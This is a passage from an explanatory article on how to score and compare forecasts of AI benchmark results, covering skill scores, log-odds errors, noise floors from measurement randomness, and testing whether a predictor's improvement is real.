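Finally, a good CRPS doesn't guarantee a good forecast at the threshold that matters for a decision. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards if a model scores above 50% on a hacking benchmark, and the model scores 52%. Predictor A gave an 80% chance to a score of 48 and 20% to 52. Predictor B gave equal chances to 55 and 75. A's CRPS is 0.64 × 4 = 2.56, which is much better than B's 3 + 0.25 × 20 = 8. But A gave only a 20% chance to a score above 50%, for a Brier score of 0.64 on that event, while B was certain of it and scored 0, the best possible.

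Threshold-weighted CRPS can reduce this problem by multiplying the Brier score at each threshold by a weight before adding the scores up. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) uses a benchmark scored with a scaled variant of this method. For the hacking benchmark, most of the weight could go to thresholds near 50%. Whoever runs the comparison should choose the weights before seeing the results, because a different choice could change the winner.

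## How can scores be compared across benchmarks and question sets?

A predictor with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 3 points on one benchmark isn't necessarily better than one with an MAE of 15 points on another, because the first benchmark may have been much easier to forecast. Brier scores on different sets of questions have the same problem. The usual remedy is to compare each predictor with a simple baseline on the same questions, but the choice of baseline can change which predictor looks better.

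### Five points at 50% and at 95%

If a predictor forecasts 50% and the model scores 55%, the model fails on 45 items in every 100 instead of the predicted 50. If the predictor forecasts 94% and the model scores 99%, the model fails on one item in every 100 instead of six. Both errors are 5 percentage points, but the first forecast overestimated the failure rate by about 11%, while the second predicted six times the actual rate.

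Measuring errors in log-odds accounts for this. The odds are the number of successes per failure, which is 1 at 50% and 19 at 95%. The log-odds of a score of s% are log(s / (100 − s)).

| Forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 5 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 0.75 |
| 94% | 99% | 5 | 1.84 |

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses log-odds to estimate the missing entries in a table of 84 models' scores on 133 benchmarks. Scores bunch together near 100% on easy benchmarks and near zero on hard ones, and converting them to log-odds spreads them out. The paper's system, BenchPress, converts its estimates back to percentages, and its median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points.

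That figure isn't comparable to GPT-5's MAE of about 15 on EvalCast, though it looks far better. The size of the worst misses doesn't affect a median, which is why Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose it. BenchPress also predicted each score from the same model's scores on other benchmarks, while GPT-5 had only a description of the test.

A serious drawback of log-odds is that they are infinite at 0% and 100%. To calculate an error for Claude Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench, an analyst would have to replace the score with a slightly lower one. If the forecast was 95%, using 99% would give an error of 1.65 and using 99.9% would give 3.96, so this arbitrary choice would matter more than the forecast.

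Errors in percentage points shrink for every forecaster when scores are near the benchmark's ceiling. The ten best models on Vals AI's leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified all scored between 90% and 97%. Someone who forecast 93.5% for each of them would have missed by at most 3.5 points, even without knowing how the models differed.

### Scores that a model could get by guessing

A score of 50% is poor on a test with two answer options, since guessing would do as well, but it is well above chance on a test with four. A common correction sets the chance level to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 100:

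corrected score = 100 × (s − c) / (100 − c),

where c is the score expected from guessing. With four options, c is 25 and a score of 50% becomes 33%. With two options, it becomes 0. The correction also stretches the errors, so a 5-point miss becomes 6.7 points with four options and 10 points with two.

GPT-5's forecasts seem to take chance levels into account. Park and colleagues rewrote 50 task descriptions, changing only the number of answer options, from 2 up to 20. More options tended to lower the predicted score in all 50 cases, and the average drop was 15.6 points. They didn't test whether the target models' real scores would fall by as much.

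The correction requires a known chance level, and many tasks don't have one. Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors in forecasts of accuracy and found that the chance level was ambiguous in 35 of the tasks. They attributed 34 errors to forecasts that stayed too close to the chance level. The correction also assumes that a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, but a model may be able to rule out some options.

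### Skill scores

A skill score is the share of a baseline's error that a predictor removes:

skill score = 1 − (predictor's error / baseline's error).

A skill score of 1, or 100%, means the forecasts were perfect. Zero means they were as accurate as the baseline, and a negative score means they were less accurate. Within one benchmark, correcting for chance doesn't change the skill score, because it multiplies the predictor's errors and the baseline's by the same factor.

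EvalCast shows why this matters. The baseline below forecasts the average of all the results every time, and GPT-5 had no search tool.

| Results forecast | GPT-5's MAE | Baseline's MAE | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 767 from 2023–2024 | 14.7 | 21.4 | 31% |
| 1,523 from 2025 | 14.8 | 23.0 | 36% |
| 79 from newly released papers | 15.0 | 25.5 | 41% |

(Versions of the paper give 14.6 or 14.8 for the 2025 results, which changes the skill score by less than one point.)

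GPT-5 did best on the oldest results and worst on the newest by MAE, but the order reverses by skill score. The newer results were more spread out and therefore harder to guess, yet GPT-5's error hardly grew. The skill scores are better evidence about GPT-5's forecasting, since the small rise in MAE could be entirely due to the newer results being harder to guess.

In the small test of human forecasters, the seven specialists had a skill score of 10%, compared with 37% for GPT-5 on the same questions.

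Comparisons between subjects need a baseline for each subject. Park and colleagues report that GPT-5's forecasts had a slightly higher MAE on mathematics benchmarks than on tests of knowledge (15.0 compared with 14.5), but also correlated more strongly with the results in mathematics (0.74 compared with 0.68). This is probably because mathematics scores vary more. If so, GPT-5 may have been better at forecasting mathematics, despite the higher MAE.

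### Choosing the baseline

EvalCast's baseline is easier to beat than it should be because it uses the mean rather than the median. The difference can be large when results are lopsided. Suppose five models score 5, 5, 10, 10 and 70. Forecasting the mean of 20 for each model gives an MAE of 20, while forecasting the median of 10 gives an MAE of 14. A predictor with an MAE of 14 would have a skill score of 30% against the mean and zero against the median.

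Using the median for EvalCast probably wouldn't undo the reversal. GPT-5's skill score on the newest results would fall to 31% only if the median's MAE were about 21.8, compared with 25.5 for the mean.

Using the mean as a baseline also requires knowing the results in advance. Against the more realistic baseline of the average result on the most similar tasks, GPT-5's skill scores are 26% on the older results and 30% on the 2025 results. A skill score is hard to interpret unless its baseline is reported too.

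Averaging skill scores across benchmarks can also mislead. Suppose a predictor's MAE is 10 points on a benchmark where the baseline's is 20, and 3 points on a nearly saturated benchmark where the baseline's is 1. The skill scores are 50% and −200%, which average −75%. Adding the two MAEs before dividing by the baseline's total gives a skill score of 1 − 13/21, or 38%. The nearly saturated benchmark dominates the average because its baseline error is so small, even though the predictor's MAE there is only 3 points.

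### Errors in different units

Dividing by a baseline's error also removes the units, so benchmarks with different scales can be compared. Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed the best-known version, the mean absolute scaled error, in 2005. It divides the forecasts' MAE by the average error that a naive method, which always repeats the previous value, made on past data. If a benchmark's record went from 40 to 48, 52 and 64, the naive errors were 8, 4 and 12, with an average of 8. Forecasts with an MAE of 6 would have a scaled error of 0.75. A value above 1 means the forecasts missed by more than the naive method did on average in the past.

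When the data are not a time series, the mean can replace the previous value as the baseline forecast. The scaled error is then 1 minus the skill score, so GPT-5's scaled error on EvalCast's older results is 0.69.

A similar calculation can bring RE-Bench, which isn't scored in percentages, into the average for the AI Digest survey. The survey gave respondents the current record but no history, so the table uses the error from predicting that the record would stay the same.

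| Benchmark | Error if no change | Error of median forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.9 | 7.1 | 0.27 |
| Cybench | 47 | 20 | 0.43 |
| OSWorld | 48.1 | 12.6 | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath (from 24%) | 16.7 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| RE-Bench | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The ratios average 0.21, so the median forecasts had about 79% less error than a forecast of no progress. That baseline is easy to beat, because hardly anyone in late 2024 expected AI to stop improving. Extending each benchmark's recent trend would have been a harder baseline.

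### Dividing by the spread of results

Bansal and colleagues used a different scaling in their October 2026 study of machine-learning experiments. Their eight tasks had three kinds of scores, including one in dollars for predicting taxi fares and one that can't exceed 1. For each idea, they calculated how much the score changed, with improvements counted as positive. They divided both the actual and predicted changes by σ, the standard deviation of all the actual changes on that task.

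Of the 288 ideas, 269 had usable results. If predictions and results follow bell curves, the share of variance explained (R²) shows how useful a model is for choosing ideas. Picking the model's top-ranked idea then gives, on average, √R² of the gain from picking the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. That fraction is about 70% for Claude Opus 5.5 (R² = 0.49) and 36% for Kimi K3 (R² = 0.13). These percentages are easier to use than an average error in σ.

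The pooled figures don't show how much results differed between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81.

All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Kimi K3 typically predicted only about 0.5σ. Scaling the predictions up to correct for this would be a mistake. Predictions based on incomplete information should vary less than the results, because forecasters can't tell in advance which ideas will have unusually large effects. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1σ, the actual change was only about 0.8σ on average. For the other four models, it was between 0.62σ and 0.72σ. These figures are the slopes of the results against the predictions, calculated by dividing each model's R² by the slope of its predictions against the results (0.49 / 0.61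 = 0.80 for Claude Opus 5.5).

The common scale also allowed other tests to be pooled. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49 but made little difference for the two weakest models. For 58 of the 66 ideas in a separate set, the results from Claude Fable 5.1's code and Kimi K3's code were within 0.25σ of each other. The models also did not clearly favor their own ideas, with an average difference of 0.01σ.

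One weakness of this scaling is that σ depends on which ideas are in the dataset. If one disastrous experiment doubled a task's σ, every scaled error on that task would be halved. Including ideas meant to make the score worse probably made the results more varied than in ordinary research.

### Why raw Brier scores don't compare

For yes/no events, the simplest baseline is a constant forecast at the base rate, the share of events that happen. Its Brier score is the uncertainty term from Murphy's decomposition, which is 0.09 when 10% of the events happen and 0.25 when half do.

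Suppose one predictor has a Brier score of 0.08 on questions where 10% of the events happen, and another has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions where half do. The first has the better score but improves on its baseline by only 11%, compared with 40% for the second.

The skill score is undefined when every outcome is the same, as in the AI Digest survey's three questions about OpenAI's risk ratings. The base rate was 100%, so the constant forecast scores zero, and calculating the skill score would require dividing by zero.

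### PredictaBoard and Winkler's score

Base rates are a particular problem for item forecasts because target models differ so much in accuracy. If a model fails every item, a predictor that always assigns a 0% chance of a correct answer would get a perfect Brier score.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested simple statistical predictors on 41 language models. Each predictor took a question from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and estimated the probability that a particular model would answer it correctly. To compare results across models, the researchers used a score that Robert Winkler proposed in 1994.

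Let c be the target model's accuracy. For each item, Winkler's score subtracts the predictor's Brier score from the Brier score of a constant forecast of c. It divides the difference by (1 − c)² if the predictor's forecast was above c, and by c² otherwise. Always forecasting c gives a score of 0, and perfect forecasts give 1.

For example, suppose a model's accuracy is 80% and the predictor correctly gives it a 90% chance of success on one item. The score is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.04 = 0.75 if the model succeeds and (0.64 − 0.81) / 0.04 = −4.25 if it fails, so the expected score is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 4.25 = 0.25. A correct forecast of 40% on another item has the same expected score, because both forecasts are halfway between the average and certainty (100% for the first item and 0% for the second). The expected score of a correct forecast is the square of that fraction.

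The best predictors scored around 0.15, about what calibrated forecasts would get by going 39% of the way from the average to certainty on every item. Most scored close to zero, and some scored below it, so they were no more useful than knowing the model's overall accuracy. The predictors did even worse on a second benchmark that they hadn't been trained on. They were deliberately basic and used only a numerical summary of each question's text, so these results are weak evidence of how well a strong language model could do the same job.

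Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how many items a user could keep while holding the model's error rate below 5%, 10% or 20%. This measure depends on both the model's accuracy and the quality of the forecasts, and the best combinations of model and forecaster weren't the same at every error rate.

### ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty

Two sets of questions can have the same base rate and still differ in difficulty. ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting, faces this problem because it regularly adds new questions. Half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and half from databases of economic and other statistics. The questions aren't specifically about AI benchmarks, but any long-running contest in benchmark forecasting would face the same problem. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds note in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the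 first group of superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that raw Brier scores worked only while everyone answered the same questions. The institute now subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For market questions on the main leaderboard, that estimate is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due, so a negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. For example, if the market price is 70%, a forecaster gives 80% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05.

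According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ability was known. The rank correlation between scores and true ability was 0.91 with the adjustment, 0.78 with a version of the Brier skill score, and 0.64 with raw Brier scores.

The leaderboard converts the results into a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

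Brier Index = (1 − √(Brier score)) × 100%.

Perfect forecasts score 100% on the index, and always saying 50% scores 50%. A reader pointed out that the index isn't strictly proper, since for a single forecast it is just 100% minus the absolute error. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed but said this doesn't affect the ranking. Taking the square root after averaging can't change the order of two averages, but rewarding forecasters for their index on each question separately would encourage them to exaggerate their confidence.

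### A score that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

An adjusted score can be negative, so the leaderboard adds the average difficulty of all the questions before taking the square root. This average changes as new questions come in, so the index can change even when a forecaster's adjusted score doesn't. Dominus shows this with the superforecasters' results on market questions. Their adjusted score has been −0.0173 since they made their forecasts in July 2024, but their published index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the average difficulty rose by 37%.

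The anchor is the same for everyone on a given day, so it doesn't change the order of the leaderboard. But comparing index values from different days can give the wrong answer. On the August leaderboard, the leading AI system had an index of 76.6 on market questions, one point ahead of the superforecasters. Comparing that 76.6 with the superforecasters' 80.3 from April would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters were still ahead. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score, which doesn't have this problem.

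Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises a more basic objection, that the comparison between humans and AI is extrapolated from different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, but the point is fair. Subtracting the market's error assumes that questions that are harder for the market are harder for everyone else by the same amount. Dominus found that when the market's error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two thirds of a unit. The adjustment therefore tends to favor forecasters who get harder questions. Correcting for this would have changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

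The information given to predictors matters much more. ForecastBench ran its own models on the same questions with and without a recent market price. The median index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored about 70.9. Adjusting for question difficulty can't make a predictor that saw the price comparable with one that didn't.

### Why MAE and Brier scores can't be averaged or converted

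MAE for benchmark scores is in percentage points and the Brier score is in squared probability, so averaging them produces a ranking that can change if the MAE is written as a fraction instead. Suppose predictor A has an MAE of 10 points and a Brier score of 0.25, and predictor B has an MAE of 12 points and a Brier score of 0.10. The averages are 5.1 for A and 6.1 for B, so A seems better. If the MAEs are written as 0.10 and 0.12, the averages are 0.175 for A and 0.11 for B, so B seems better.

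Mean absolute error and Brier score can't be converted into each other, because the Brier score also depends on how close the thresholds are to the results. Even the square root of a Brier score measures error in probabilities, not in benchmark scores.

Skill scores have no units, but a skill score for absolute error still isn't directly comparable to one for squared error. If each of a predictor's errors were 30% smaller than the baseline's, its skill score would be 30% for absolute error and 51% for squared error, because 0.7² is 0.49. It is safer to report the two skill scores side by side than to combine them.

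### How lead time changes difficulty

Forecasts also get harder as the time between the forecast and the result grows. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured this on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that regularly adds new problems. They grouped the problems by release month and used each model's score on one month's problems to predict its score on a later month's. The MAE was 8.2 points when the earlier score was one month old and 18.7 points when it was twelve months old.

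The models didn't change, so the growing error came from changes in the problems and perhaps from models having seen some of the older problems in training. The researchers repeated the analysis with equal numbers of problems from each month and still found that the error was about 8 points larger at twelve months than at one. Forecasting the best score by any future model would also involve uncertainty about new models.

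At a lead time of one month, an MAE of 10 points would therefore be worse than repeating the old score, with a skill score of −22%, but at twelve months its skill score would be 47%. A fair baseline has the same lead time as the forecasts it is compared with.

The baseline should also use the latest information available when the forecast is made. Thomas and colleagues tested Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, on LiveCodeBench, and its forecasts for the next month had an MAE of 8.8 points. Averaging all of a model's past monthly scores gave an MAE of 15.5, so Chronos-2 has a skill score of 43% against that baseline. Repeating the latest month's score gave an MAE of 8.5, so its skill score against that baseline is −4%.

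Even a few days of extra information can affect scores on yes/no questions. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, but measures difficulty with the price on the due date. Across 3,175 questions, Dominus calculated a Brier score of 0.084 for the older price and 0.077 for the newer one. A forecaster who only copied the older price would therefore seem slightly worse than the market, because the due-date price reflected ten more days of news.

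## How good could a perfect predictor's score be?

A benchmark result contains measurement error. The result would probably have been a little different if the developers had chosen different items of the same kind or run the same model again. A perfect predictor knows the true probability of every possible result, but not which result will occur. The noise floor is the mean absolute error (MAE) or Brier score that this predictor would still get. An MAE of 5 points is poor if the floor is 1 point and nearly perfect if the floor is 4.5.

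### Where the randomness comes from

A benchmark's items are only a small sample of the tasks it is supposed to represent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, another 100 questions could easily reverse their order, because the number of correct answers typically varies by about 5 from one set of questions to the next.

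The model's answers also vary. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero it should always choose the most likely word, but small rounding differences in the hardware still make runs diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs in each of 12 set-ups. The best and worst runs in each set-up were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and temperature zero didn't reduce the variation. In two of the temperature-zero runs, Qwen3-32B's reasoning on one item was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then differed by a phrase. In one run the model then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the item.

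Training also adds randomness because it uses random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. Training a model again with another seed produces a slightly different model. Wang notes that a training seed can affect many items together, so adding items doesn't average out its effect as it would the randomness in independent answers. Randomness from training matters most for forecasts about models that don't exist yet. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which covers 465 language models and 30 benchmarks, reports that predictions of large models' results from small ones were less accurate on benchmarks where scores fluctuated more during training.

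Differences in set-up can affect scores much more than any of this. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with the minimal harness that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote, and 34.9% with another harness. A predictor who knows the harness can allow for the difference. If the forecast question doesn't specify the harness and both are equally likely, even someone who knows both averages will miss by about 14 points.

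Scoring can be inconsistent too. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, submitted programs written by 16 models to the official judge of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. About 8% of the 15,840 submissions failed for using too much time or memory. The judge's timing varies, so some of these programs might have passed if submitted again.

### The floor for mean absolute error

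Suppose that a benchmark's n items are a random sample, and that the model would solve a share p of all the items the developers could have chosen. Each item then has a result of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of that result is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The average of n independent results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the gap between the measured accuracy and p.

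A perfect predictor forecasts p. Unless n is very small, the possible results roughly follow a bell curve around p, and the average distance from the center of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. Therefore

MAE floor ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Items | True accuracy | Standard error | MAE floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 9.1 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 50% | 5.0 points | 4.0 points |
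| 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | 1.4 points |

Halving the floor takes four times as many items. The floor is highest at an accuracy of 50% and falls toward zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%.

These floors are well below most of the forecasting errors described so far. For a model with a true accuracy of 82% on Cybench's 39 usable items, the floor is 4.9 points, while the AI Digest survey's median forecast missed by 20 points. GPT-5's MAE on EvalCast was about 15 points. If every EvalCast result had been an accuracy score based on only 100 items, the floor would have been at most 4 points.

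The formula assumes that the developers drew each item independently from a much larger population, which is often untrue. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong, so the questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. The MAE floor rises in proportion to the standard error.

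### When the items are already fixed

Every model that takes SWE-bench Verified gets the same 500 items. A perfect predictor would know the probability pᵢ that the model solves each one, so the choice of items would no longer be a source of uncertainty. Miller splits the variance into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

The first part comes from randomness in the model's answers. The second comes from differences in difficulty between items, and it affects the score only if the items could have been different.

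Suppose a model always solves 70% of 500 items, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on the other 20%. Its expected accuracy is 80%, as in the last row of the table. But only the uncertain items vary between runs, so the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 instead of 0.16. The standard error falls to 1.0 point, and the MAE floor falls to 0.8 points.

Real runs show a similar reduction. Devstral-2's ten scores around 63.5% had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about half the 2.2 that the random-sample formula gives. A perfect predictor's expected mean absolute error in forecasting one more run would therefore be about 0.9 points.

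Repeated runs vary less because many items have the same result every time. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, about 80% of the problems had the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs of a model. That share can be much lower. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports that 16 of its 32 scenarios had mixed results over five runs of the same model.

If most items are stable, repeating the runs does little to show how the model would do on new items. Zhou and colleagues calculated that, for the median model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for new items by only 14%. In Miller's hypothetical case, where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the reduction would be 42%.

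Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of the floor. Their results on an item differ with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is about half the share of items that change. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, 113 of 980 items (11.5%) changed between two identical runs at temperature zero. This gives an average of 0.058 and a standard error of √(0.058 / 980), or about 0.8 points. The true standard error is probably higher, because items from the same software project could change together. In one project, the model solved five items in the first run and none in the second.

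Some results vary much more between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can make programs run faster, reports scores of 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% for three runs of Hy4-Preview. Someone who forecast their average, 35.8%, for every run would still have an MAE of 2.9 points.

### The floor for the Brier score

For a yes/no event with true probability q, no predictor can have an expected Brier score below q(1 − q), because that term of the score doesn't depend on the forecast. Over many events, this floor is the average of q(1 − q).

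Hoessly shows that the expected score of perfect forecasts can't exceed b(1 − b), where b is the average of the true probabilities. It reaches that limit when every event has the same probability. If 20 events each have a 40% chance, forecasting 40% every time is perfect, so no predictor can expect to do better. Even a perfect predictor can therefore have a skill score near zero when the events have similar probabilities.

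For item forecasts, the Brier floor is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the same quantity that determines how much the total score varies between runs. The floor for forecasting a single WatchPoint run would be about 0.058. Nobody can rerun a one-time event such as a company passing 90% on a benchmark by a certain date, so its floor can only be guessed.

The floor falls when each outcome is a success rate over several attempts. If the model attempts an item K times independently, the variance of its success rate is q(1 − q)/K, and a forecast of p has an expected squared error of

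(p − q)² + q(1 − q)/K.

With a true probability of 70%, the floor is 0.21 for one attempt and 0.021 for ten.

Li, Shung and Stadie calculated such a floor in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026). They trained language models to estimate, before answering a question, their chance of answering it correctly with the information available. The questions came from emergency-room records (MIMIC), medical exam cases (MedQA) and multi-step questions about Wikipedia articles (MuSiQue). A model answered each question ten times for each set of information, and the outcome was the share of those answers that were correct.

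The true probabilities were unknown, so the researchers estimated the floor from the observed success rates. Because the observed rate r varies around the true probability q, r(1 − r) is on average only (K − 1)/K times q(1 − q). Dividing r(1 − r) by K − 1 instead of K corrects for this. For example, seven correct answers out of ten give an estimated floor of 0.21 / 9 ≈ 0.023.

The first two columns of numbers below are averages over four models. The last two show what the floor and score would be if each outcome were a single answer. That floor is ten times the original, and the score rises by the same amount as the floor.

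| Questions | Floor, ten answers | Score, ten answers | Floor, one answer | Score, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.003 | 0.092 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| MedQA | 0.008 | 0.111 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| MuSiQue | 0.007 | 0.097 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

With ten answers, the scores are at least 13 times the floor, so nearly all of the error comes from the predictor. With one answer, noise would account for a quarter of the MIMIC score and more than 40% of the other two, even though the forecasts would be the same.

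### TasteVal's floor for experiment results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimated a noise floor for predictions of machine-learning experiments. It tests how well AI models design experiments. The model being tested describes an experiment, and a second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the score. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Human experts worked under the same conditions.

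The prediction test used 1,173 experiments from 120 runs. Each run was one model's or person's attempt at one of four tasks. The predictor read the task, the description of the new experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run. It then predicted the new experiment's score. The researchers left out experiments whose descriptions referred to earlier ones, and those with fewer than two earlier scores.

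They divided each error by the average change between consecutive earlier scores in the run, and capped the result at 2 so that a few huge misses wouldn't dominate the average. They then averaged these scaled errors within each task and then across the four tasks.

To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers chose 24 experiments, six from each task, and ran each nine more times with new training seeds. They used the variation in these scores to calculate that a predictor who always knows an experiment's true average score would have an expected error of 0.211, or about a fifth of an ordinary change between experiments. By comparison, repeating the run's last score gave an error of 0.608, and repeating its best score so far gave 0.561.

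Jaffe and Sherburn report that models have closed half of the gap between the last-score baseline and the floor, which implies an error of about 0.41. An ordinary skill score would be about 33%, because it takes zero error as the best possible result. The same models have closed about 43% of the gap if it is measured from the best-score baseline of 0.561.

The researchers call 0.211 a lower bound because it covers only the noise from training and scoring. The Coder can also implement the same description in several correct ways, which may produce different scores, and the predictor can't know which one it will write. The real floor is therefore probably higher than 0.211, and the models are probably closer to it than that figure implies. If the floor were 0.30, for example, an error of 0.41 would mean the models had closed about 64% of the gap.

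The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. This date depends heavily on the curve they chose, which levels off at exactly 0.211. If the lowest achievable error is higher than that, the error can't fall as far as the curve predicts.

### What the floor does to a gain

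Suppose a new predictor reduces the MAE from 6 points to 5 on questions with a floor of 4. That is a reduction of 17%, which sounds modest. But only 2 of the original 6 points were removable, and the new predictor removed one of them, or half:

share of removable error removed = (old error − new error) / (old error − floor).

With a floor of 1, the same improvement would remove only a fifth of the reducible error. This share is sensitive to the estimated floor when scores are close to it. For example, raising the floor from 4 to 4.5 would increase the share from one half to two thirds.

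Removing half of the removable MAE doesn't halve the predictor's own error, which is the distance between its forecasts and the true accuracies. Noise sometimes cancels part of that error, so the average sizes of the two don't simply add. If both follow independent bell curves centered on zero, the squares of those averages add instead. Cutting the MAE from 6 points to 5, with 4 points of noise, then reduces the predictor's own average error by a third, from √(6² − 4²) = 4.5 points to √(5² − 4²) = 3 points.

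A predictor can score below the floor by luck when there are only a few questions. If it stays well below the floor over many questions, either the estimated floor is too high or the predictor had information about the results.

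## When is a difference between two predictors a real gain?

Suppose a team gives its language-model predictor a search tool, and the predictor's Brier score on 100 forecast questions improves from 0.20 to 0.18. The gain is real if it would reappear, on average, with new questions of the same kind and new runs of both versions. Two averages from a single run can't establish that, so the team also needs to know how much the improvement varied from question to question, how many versions it tried, and whether the search tool found the outcomes of any of the questions.

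### Other causes of a better score

A language model's forecasts vary from run to run, so a new version may score better only by chance. To reduce this noise, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) collected five forecasts per question from each of 12 models and scored each model's average. If a model is fine-tuned, its score also depends on the random seed used in training.

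The new version may also be better only at the kinds of questions that happened to be on the list. A list also provides less information than its length suggests if many of its questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of political and economic questions about 2025, asked in September 2024. Many of the outcomes depended on who would win the presidential election, so a predictor that treated one candidate's victory as certain would do very well if that candidate won and very badly otherwise. Similarly, the release of one strong AI model can settle questions about several benchmarks in the same direction.

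The team may also have tried several prompts, or calculated several scores, and reported the best one.

### Leaked outcomes

If the search tool reveals the outcomes of 10 of the 100 questions, the new version can score zero on those ten. If the old version averaged 0.20 on them, this lowers the overall score by 0.02, which is the whole gain. A significance test can't distinguish such a gain from better forecasting.

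Search tools are especially risky because they can give the new version information that the old one lacked. Park and colleagues first tried GPT-5's built-in web search on EvalCast and found that it made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so they switched to their own search tool, which excluded those papers. Limiting a search by date can still let later information through. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages from January to September 2024 and got one, dated January 14, that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October.

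How questions are selected can also reveal their outcomes. Suppose a test in 2026 uses only settled questions, and one asks whether a model will pass 90% on some benchmark before 2030. The outcome must be yes, because a "no" couldn't be known until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset had settled early, so answering them took no forecasting. In another dataset, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

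If the new predictor uses a newer language model, that model's training data may include the outcomes. Developers publish training cutoff dates, but Paleka and colleagues consider these unreliable and treat the release date as the only strict limit on what the training data can include. *ForecastGym* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, used four main models released before its questions opened on September 14, 2026. It marks a fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, as released after the questions had settled, although that model's reported cutoff is April. The test also withholds 6.5% of search results to hide market prices, because a predictor could use them to copy other people's forecasts.

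Training examples can be too similar to the test questions even when they don't contain the outcomes. In their November 2026 study of forecasting training runs, Zhao and colleagues retrained NCPL, an existing statistical predictor, on past runs. Its skill score was 0.79 when the training data included runs from the same set of experiments as the test run, and 0.28 when it didn't.

### A comparison step by step

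Once the team has ruled out leaks, it can compare the two versions as follows:

1. Before the test, name the main score, the questions and the number of runs.
2. Run both versions several times on the same questions, with nothing different except the change under test.
3. For each question, average each version's score over its runs and subtract the new average from the old one. This is the paired difference, and a positive value is a gain.
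4. Average the paired differences. Divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error of the gain.
5. Recalculate the standard error with related questions in groups.
6. Report the gain with a 95% interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below it to 1.96 above.

Miller recommended most of these steps in November 2024 for comparing language models' benchmark scores. At the time, developers usually highlighted the highest score without testing whether the difference was significant. The same statistics work for predictors, with forecast questions in place of benchmark items.

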